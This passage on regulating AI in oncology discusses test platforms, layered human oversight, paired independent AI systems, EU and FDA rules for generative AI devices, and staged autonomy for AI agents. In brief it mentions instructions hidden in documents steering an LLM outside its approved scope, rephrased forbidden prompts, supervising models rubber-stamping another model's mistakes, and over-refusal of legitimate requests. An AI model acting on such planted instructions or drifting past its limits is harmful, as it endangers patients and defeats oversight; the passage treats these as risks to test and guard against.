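The authors see great promise in these platforms but warn that developers may overfit their models to artificial tests. This can happen even without cheating. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a program, each right in 80% of cases, to the same test of 200 cases. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically reach about 85% by luck alone. The company would choose that version, and hospitals would get a program no better than the other 19. A platform can limit this by keeping the cases secret, restricting the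 number of attempts and replacing cases regularly. Replacing cases is difficult for rare cancers, which may have only 200 well-documented cases in total.

A second limitation is that the proposed platforms test the model without the doctor. Scores alone therefore can't show whether a program will help or harm patients, which also depends on whether oncologists trust it when it is wrong and whether it catches mistakes they tend to make. For these reasons, Derraz and colleagues would use test platforms only together with other methods. In 2026, Freyer and colleagues similarly proposed starting with benchmarks and simulations, then moving to supervised use in the clinic and allowing the software more autonomy in steps.

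### Human oversight in the company, the hospital and the clinic

Approval mostly covers the manufacturer's design. A program can pass every test and still fail in a particular hospital because the laboratory there reports results in different units or because nobody reads the alerts. Derraz and colleagues discuss proposals for several layers of qualified human supervision during development, before a hospital introduces the software, while doctors are using it, and afterwards.

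For a program that adjusts chemotherapy doses, oncologists at the company might set the maximum change it can propose. The hospital would test it on old patient records before using it for treatment, and the treating doctor would approve each new dose. A hospital committee could review side effects every month and turn the program off if they increased. Gilbert, Kather, Derraz and coauthors argue that if each layer of oversight has defined responsibilities based on the risks, regulators could give developers more freedom to change the software.

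They particularly admire the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Congress did not pass. It would have made healthcare systems assess the impact of algorithms before and after introducing them. They warn that more oversight without more resources could overload staff with administration, and these impact assessments would be a heavy burden for the hospitals that Mello describes. Extra layers of oversight can also create false confidence if the hospital assumes that the manufacturer has checked the program and the doctor assumes the hospital has.

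Freyer and colleagues match the amount of supervision to the type of system. With narrow software, a human should take part in each decision ("human in the loop"). With broader systems, the human may instead monitor the system and intervene when necessary ("human on the loop"). They explain that existing law already gives hospitals some responsibilities, such as configuring AI systems and monitoring their use. Under the AI Act, a hospital that significantly modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider. A hospital that retrained the dosing program on its own patients might therefore take on many of the manufacturer's duties.

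### Two AI systems for the same patient

Derraz and colleagues suggest that doctors could use LLMs and generalist models more safely if the rules required at least two fully independent AI systems to analyse each case. The oncologist would compare both recommendations with their own opinion. The systems would have to use different training data, different AI methods or both, because similar systems would probably share biases and weaknesses. They point out that several companies are usually working on the same problem anyway, so paying for two systems may be less wasteful than it seems.

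The benefit of a second system depends on how often both systems make the same mistake. In a hypothetical example, an oncologist asks two systems whether a patient should receive a certain drug, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the errors are correlated, the probability that both are wrong is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where p is each system's error rate and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

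| Result in 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 810 | 855 |
| Systems disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Both systems wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Wrong answers among cases where they agree | 1.2% | 6.0% |

When the two systems in the correlated pair agree, they are wrong about five times as often as the other pair, even though the correlated pair would seem more dependable to the oncologist because it disagrees half as often. A hospital therefore could not rely on the rate of agreement to judge a pair, and would have to run both systems on cases with known answers and count the errors they share in each important group of patients. With more than two possible treatments, the systems might make different mistakes, and their disagreement would at least alert the doctor.

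Two AI systems from different companies, trained on different datasets, are not necessarily independent. Both datasets may draw on the same published trials, which often include few older and sicker patients. The systems also receive the same patient record, so if the laboratory has swapped two biopsies, both may confidently recommend the wrong drug.

Disagreements between the systems also create work for the oncologist, who would have to resolve 180 in every 1,000 cases if the systems' errors were independent, and might simply choose the answer closest to their first opinion. The authors think that paired systems could also work without a doctor, in apps that adjust a patient's dose at home. Such an app would need a safe response to disagreement, perhaps to leave the dose unchanged and call the clinic, although an unchanged dose would be dangerous with some side effects.

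Freyer and colleagues discuss "agentic oversight", a related idea from other researchers in which one LLM supervises the output of another. The supervising model receives the first model's answer, so it may approve a plausible mistake that it would not have made alone. Freyer and colleagues would require a record of every failure of the supervising model, clear responsibility for it and a way for humans to override the system.

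### The EU's device reform and the AI Act

In the EU, these models would have to fit within medical device law and the AI Act, both of which are changing. AI software that needs a notified body's certificate under device law also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so its manufacturer must meet both laws' requirements on matters such as risk management and technical documentation. Many of these requirements are similar.

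On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices* explains. AI devices would then be regulated mainly under device law, but the Commission could add requirements based on those in the AI Act, and the law firm expects it to restore much of the Act's substance this way. The change would reduce the overlap between laws that Derraz and colleagues criticise, but would not by itself let a model learn continuously or exempt decision support from device law. It could also remove the AI Act's provision for changes to an AI system that are specified in advance, unless device law had an equivalent.

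The German testing association TÜV-Verband opposed the plan in a September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), which warns against quietly taking devices out of the AI Act as part of the wider reform. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn money from testing, so they have an interest in the outcome, as manufacturers do.

The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. The reform cannot become law until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

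The EU has given manufacturers more time to comply with the AI Act. In May 2026 negotiators reached a political agreement to postpone deadlines and reduce double regulation, as Wery (2026) describes in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* The amendment took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by sector laws, including medical devices, for which the deadline had been August 2027. Hogan Lovells advised manufacturers to keep preparing for the AI Act even if their devices might be removed from its scope, because the technical requirements would probably change little.

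## Generalist models and AI agents in cancer care

Most of these oversight approaches suit software with a specific purpose, such as adjusting a chemotherapy dose. Gilbert and Kather's comment *Guardrails for the use of generalist AI in cancer care* (2024) addresses AI models that have no single purpose. They argue that approval requires a fixed intended purpose, but a generalist model has too many possible uses to test them all beforehand.

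According to TU Dresden's statement on Gilbert and Kather's comment, every international framework excluded generalist models in 2024. Gilbert and Kather therefore see "a stark choice" between radically adapting the rules, blocking the models and restricting them to narrower uses.

The FDA has since accepted the premise about testing. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content), it wrote that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The choice is less stark than Gilbert and Kather make it, because policy-makers can combine the options. For example, they could approve a model for ten kinds of question now, block the rest, and add an eleventh once someone has tested the model on it.

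### Restricting the prompts

Gilbert suggests a hybrid if the law stays as it is. A manufacturer would get a generalist model approved as a medical device, and users could enter only certain clinical prompts. For the patient with colorectal cancer, doctors might be able to ask the product to find suspicious spots in the endoscopy video, grade the tissue sample and list earlier treatments. The manufacturer could test each function on cases with known answers. An oncologist could not ask other questions, such as whether bleeding three years earlier should change the reading of the slides.

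Gilbert is unhappy with this solution because it gives up the model's ability to answer new questions and combine different kinds of data. But nobody has checked the model's answers to those questions, and some would help patients while others would harm them. To find out how much benefit the narrow track gives up, researchers would have to put unforeseen questions to a generalist model and compare its answers with what doctors conclude without it.

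The restriction also has to work in practice, which is easy to ensure if doctors choose from a fixed menu of requests. If they can type freely, they may phrase a forbidden question as a permitted one, and instructions hidden in a document can also lead an LLM outside its permitted scope. The FDA is considering tests for this, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Testers would try to push the software outside its scope and hold long conversations to see whether it drifts. Software that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail.

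### UpDoc's insulin software

The best example of a narrow track so far comes from diabetes care. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain such clearances, describes how it works in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). A clinician enters the dosing instructions, glucose targets and safety limits. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms to a conversational program by voice or text. A separate program calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules, and the same data always produce the same dose.

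UpDoc went through the FDA's 510(k) route, which is for devices similar enough to one already on the market. The older device was d-Nav, which also calculates insulin doses. The public summary lists non-clinical tests but no clinical ones. The FDA also approved a plan for later changes (a PCCP), which requires the company to keep the fixed dosing logic.

UpDoc's conversational program apparently only collects facts and passes on the result, a narrower role than Gilbert describes, since he would limit the questions but let the generalist model answer them. Innolitics therefore sees the main risk as the program recording the wrong facts. A patient might mention a reading of 180 from yesterday and 110 from today. If the program logs 180 as today's reading, the dosing rules will produce the wrong dose even if they are coded correctly. A similar cancer app could ask patients about diarrhoea during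 chemotherapy and apply their oncologist's rule for when to pause the tablets, but it could not choose between two drugs.

The sources disagree about how much generative AI the FDA has cleared. UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had clearance for what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing LLMs. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, connects this announcement with the December clearance. Innolitics was unsure in June whether both concerned the same version, and notes that the FDA's public record does not name a language model. MedTech Dive has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement. The clearance does show that the FDA accepts a conversational program built around fixed dosing rules, probably with an LLM in it.

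### Physicians and unapproved chatbots

Oncologists can type a question into an ordinary chatbot if their approved product can't answer it. Gilbert and Kather think it will be impossible to stop patients and medical experts from using general models or unapproved decision support. They therefore want physicians to keep their central role and act as "empowered information interpreters". For example, a patient might bring in a new drug suggested by a chatbot, and the oncologist would know that the patient's kidneys could not tolerate it.

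Having a doctor interpret a chatbot's advice protects only patients who ask the doctor about it, not someone who stops taking tablets at home because a chatbot advised it. The doctor also needs time to check the advice and enough information about where it came from.

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has issued guidance for this kind of everyday use. Twenty experts reviewed the literature between November 2024 and February 2025 and agreed on recommendations through a Delphi process, in which panel members rate statements over several rounds. *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) distinguishes three types of use:

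| Type of use | What the experts recommend |
|---|---|
| Applications for patients | Complement professional advice without replacing it, within a supervised course of care |
| Applications for health professionals | Systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring |
| Background systems in the institution | Systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring |

The guidance can cover practices that device law may miss, such as a hospital's use of an LLM to sort its records. But it is based on expert agreement rather than trials of the recommendations, and a professional society cannot take a product off the market. Its advice on applications for patients depends on a clinic taking part, but patients often turn to a chatbot because no clinician is available. One system may also fall under all three types if it searches the hospital's records, suggests a treatment to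 the oncologist and then writes to the patient.

### Calls to enforce the existing law

In 2023, Gilbert took a stricter position on chatbots, arguing with four coauthors in *Nature Medicine* that LLM chatbots need approval as medical devices. In TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), he called them "unsafe tools when it comes to medical advice". The five coauthors considered almost all medical uses of LLMs subject to regulation in both the EU and the US. They said that no existing LLM was explainable, predictable and correct enough while also having low bias and verifiable outputs.

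In August 2024, four months after the comment on generalist models, Gilbert, Kather and two colleagues urged authorities to enforce existing law. They argued that an app that gives laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device in both jurisdictions, and that unapproved apps that do this were on the market. In TU Dresden's *Safe use of large language models in medicine* (2024), Gilbert calls for both suitable methods for evaluating the new technology and enforcement in clear cases where unsafe apps are on sale.

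These positions are compatible with the call for new rules, since one can want a law enforced until parliament replaces it. The 2023 paper also explored new frameworks. Enforcement even helps reform, because a company has little reason to pay for approval by any route if its competitors can sell the same product without it.

Enforcement is harder to reconcile with the claim that nobody can prevent unofficial use. An authority can remove an app sold as a cancer adviser, but the patient can still put the same question to a general chatbot whose maker declares no medical purpose. Strict enforcement might therefore move some users from specialised medical apps to products not designed for medicine. The authors respond by pointing to the physician's central role, which has the limits described above.

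### A three-stage plan for AI agents

An AI agent goes further than a chatbot by carrying out a series of steps. The LLM calls on databases and on tools for image analysis, note-taking, clinical guidance and patient data. It also chooses the next step, handles errors and determines when the task is complete. To prepare a case for a tumour board, an agent might collect the patient's records, have a tool measure the tumour on a scan, look up the guideline and draft a recommendation.

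Someone has to test an agent's whole sequence of steps, because approving each tool separately would not be enough. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right in only about 82% of cases (0.98 to the power of 10). The agent may detect some of its mistakes, but it may also carry them into later steps, for example by looking up the guideline for the wrong tumour stage.

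In the comment *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (2025), Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, including Kather and Gilbert, propose changes in three stages. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) summarises them.

Regulators could act immediately by extending enforcement discretion to agents, or by classifying some systems with a medical purpose as non-devices. The choice matters for safety because an agent under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, so the regulator can resume enforcement if patients come to harm, without first having to change the classification. Both options would also let companies sell agents without the usual evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the group's call for enforcement a year earlier. To be consistent, the group would need a test that separates the agents regulators should tolerate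 from the unsafe apps they should remove, and the university's summary does not include one.

In the medium term, the authors want voluntary alternative pathways and other adaptive frameworks alongside the existing routes. A company that chose such a pathway would face less scrutiny before launch and more afterwards, with data from actual use and repeated updates. If the company broke the terms, the regulator could move its product to the ordinary route. The authors consider these pathways the most effective and realistic part of the plan.

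The threat of the ordinary route is stronger than it sounds, because the authors expect that autonomous agents will probably remain impossible to introduce in the medium term without substantial reform. If so, moving an agent to that route would amount to taking it off the market. Companies would have good reason to comply, but a regulator might hesitate to use the sanction once hundreds of hospitals relied on the agent. The sanction also addresses misconduct, and an honest company's agent may still perform badly. The pathway would need separate rules for poor performance, such as a maximum error rate above which the company must suspend the product.

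The authors do not think that regulatory sandboxes can replace these pathways. Sandboxes give some flexibility for testing, but they require too much work and commitment from the authorities for widespread deployment. This objection is fair, but it also applies in part to the alternative pathways the authors prefer. Somebody has to read the monitoring data from every agent on such a pathway, and if regulators leave this to the companies, they depend on the companies to report their own failures.

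Gilbert, Kather, Derraz and coauthors discuss eventually regulating AI agents in a similar way to doctors. An agent would go through structured training and gain autonomy only after showing that it performs safely and effectively. In cancer care, it might first draft recommendations that an oncologist checks line by line, then order routine blood tests by itself, and much later adjust doses within set limits.

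The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can assume that someone who calculates a difficult dose correctly can also read a simple table, but an LLM may calculate the dose correctly and still misread the table. A company can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a doctor's habits change slowly. An agent that misunderstands a guideline would repeat the error in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's error affects that doctor's patients. On the other hand, developers can test an agent on thousands of cases before it treats anyone, and a medical school could not test a student on that many.

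### The FDA's competency assessment

In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA describes a similar idea, a possible "competency assessment" before approval, inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated. According to Innolitics, the paper cites the 2025 Dresden article along with two American proposals from 2026. Several groups were suggesting much the same thing, so the similarity does not show that the Dresden group influenced the agency.

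The FDA would first place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. A manufacturer could not lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA might expect more evidence for functions with higher risk.

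The assessment would have two parts. In the first, the developer would test the finished product on many cases covering clinical knowledge, recognition of emergencies, admission of uncertainty and performance in different groups of patients. Agents would also have to detect when a tool fails and ask a human before taking an irreversible step.

The second part, clinical confirmation, could take five forms, including a review of old patient data and a prospective study. Another is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but staff do not see its output. A hospital could run an agent this way alongside its tumour board for a year and compare their recommendations without putting patients at risk. The hospital would learn how often the agent and the board agree, but not whether patients would have done better with the agent's choice in cases where the two disagreed.

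The FDA has not decided what AI should be compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports two candidates, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. The choice could decide whether a product passes. If the median oncologist agrees with an expert panel in 80 of 100 cases and the software agrees in 85, the software beats the median oncologist but disagrees with the panel 15 times. Software would get no credit under either standard for being right when the whole panel was wrong. To identify such cases, researchers would need to know how patients fared.

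Like the Dresden authors, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomes the idea because it would be cheaper for companies and give the agency more information. A specialist in device regulation is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). She says earlier FDA guidance already allowed such a trade in some cases, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

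None of this is policy yet. The FDA says in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it is not proposing any change, and it leaves open whether the law would allow these approaches. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not propose a separate framework for agents and that formal policy may be months or years away. It adds that the FDA approved the first PCCPs around 2020, years before Congress authorised them. Individual decisions like the one on UpDoc may therefore shape practice before any guidance appears.

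### Responses to the FDA

The agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight. Business groups support that principle but object to parts of the plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants clear criteria and worked examples. It fears that small differences in how a manufacturer describes a product could lead to very different requirements, so that companies would design around the boundaries.

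The Chamber also rejects broad claims of "competency" and wants developers to test specific tasks for a declared use. That would make results easier to interpret, since a good average score can hide a dangerous weakness in one task. But users of a generalist model will ask for tasks that are not on the list, which is the problem Gilbert and Kather started with. A regulator could require both a broad examination and separate tests of the most dangerous tasks, such as changing a chemotherapy dose.

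Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Gilbert and Kather give physicians a central role, but an oncologist can interpret a model's advice without being able to tell whether the company tested the model properly, so it is reasonable to make the company answer for faults in the software. The providers' argument is weaker when a hospital uses a product outside its approved scope, or when a doctor approves its suggestions without reading them.
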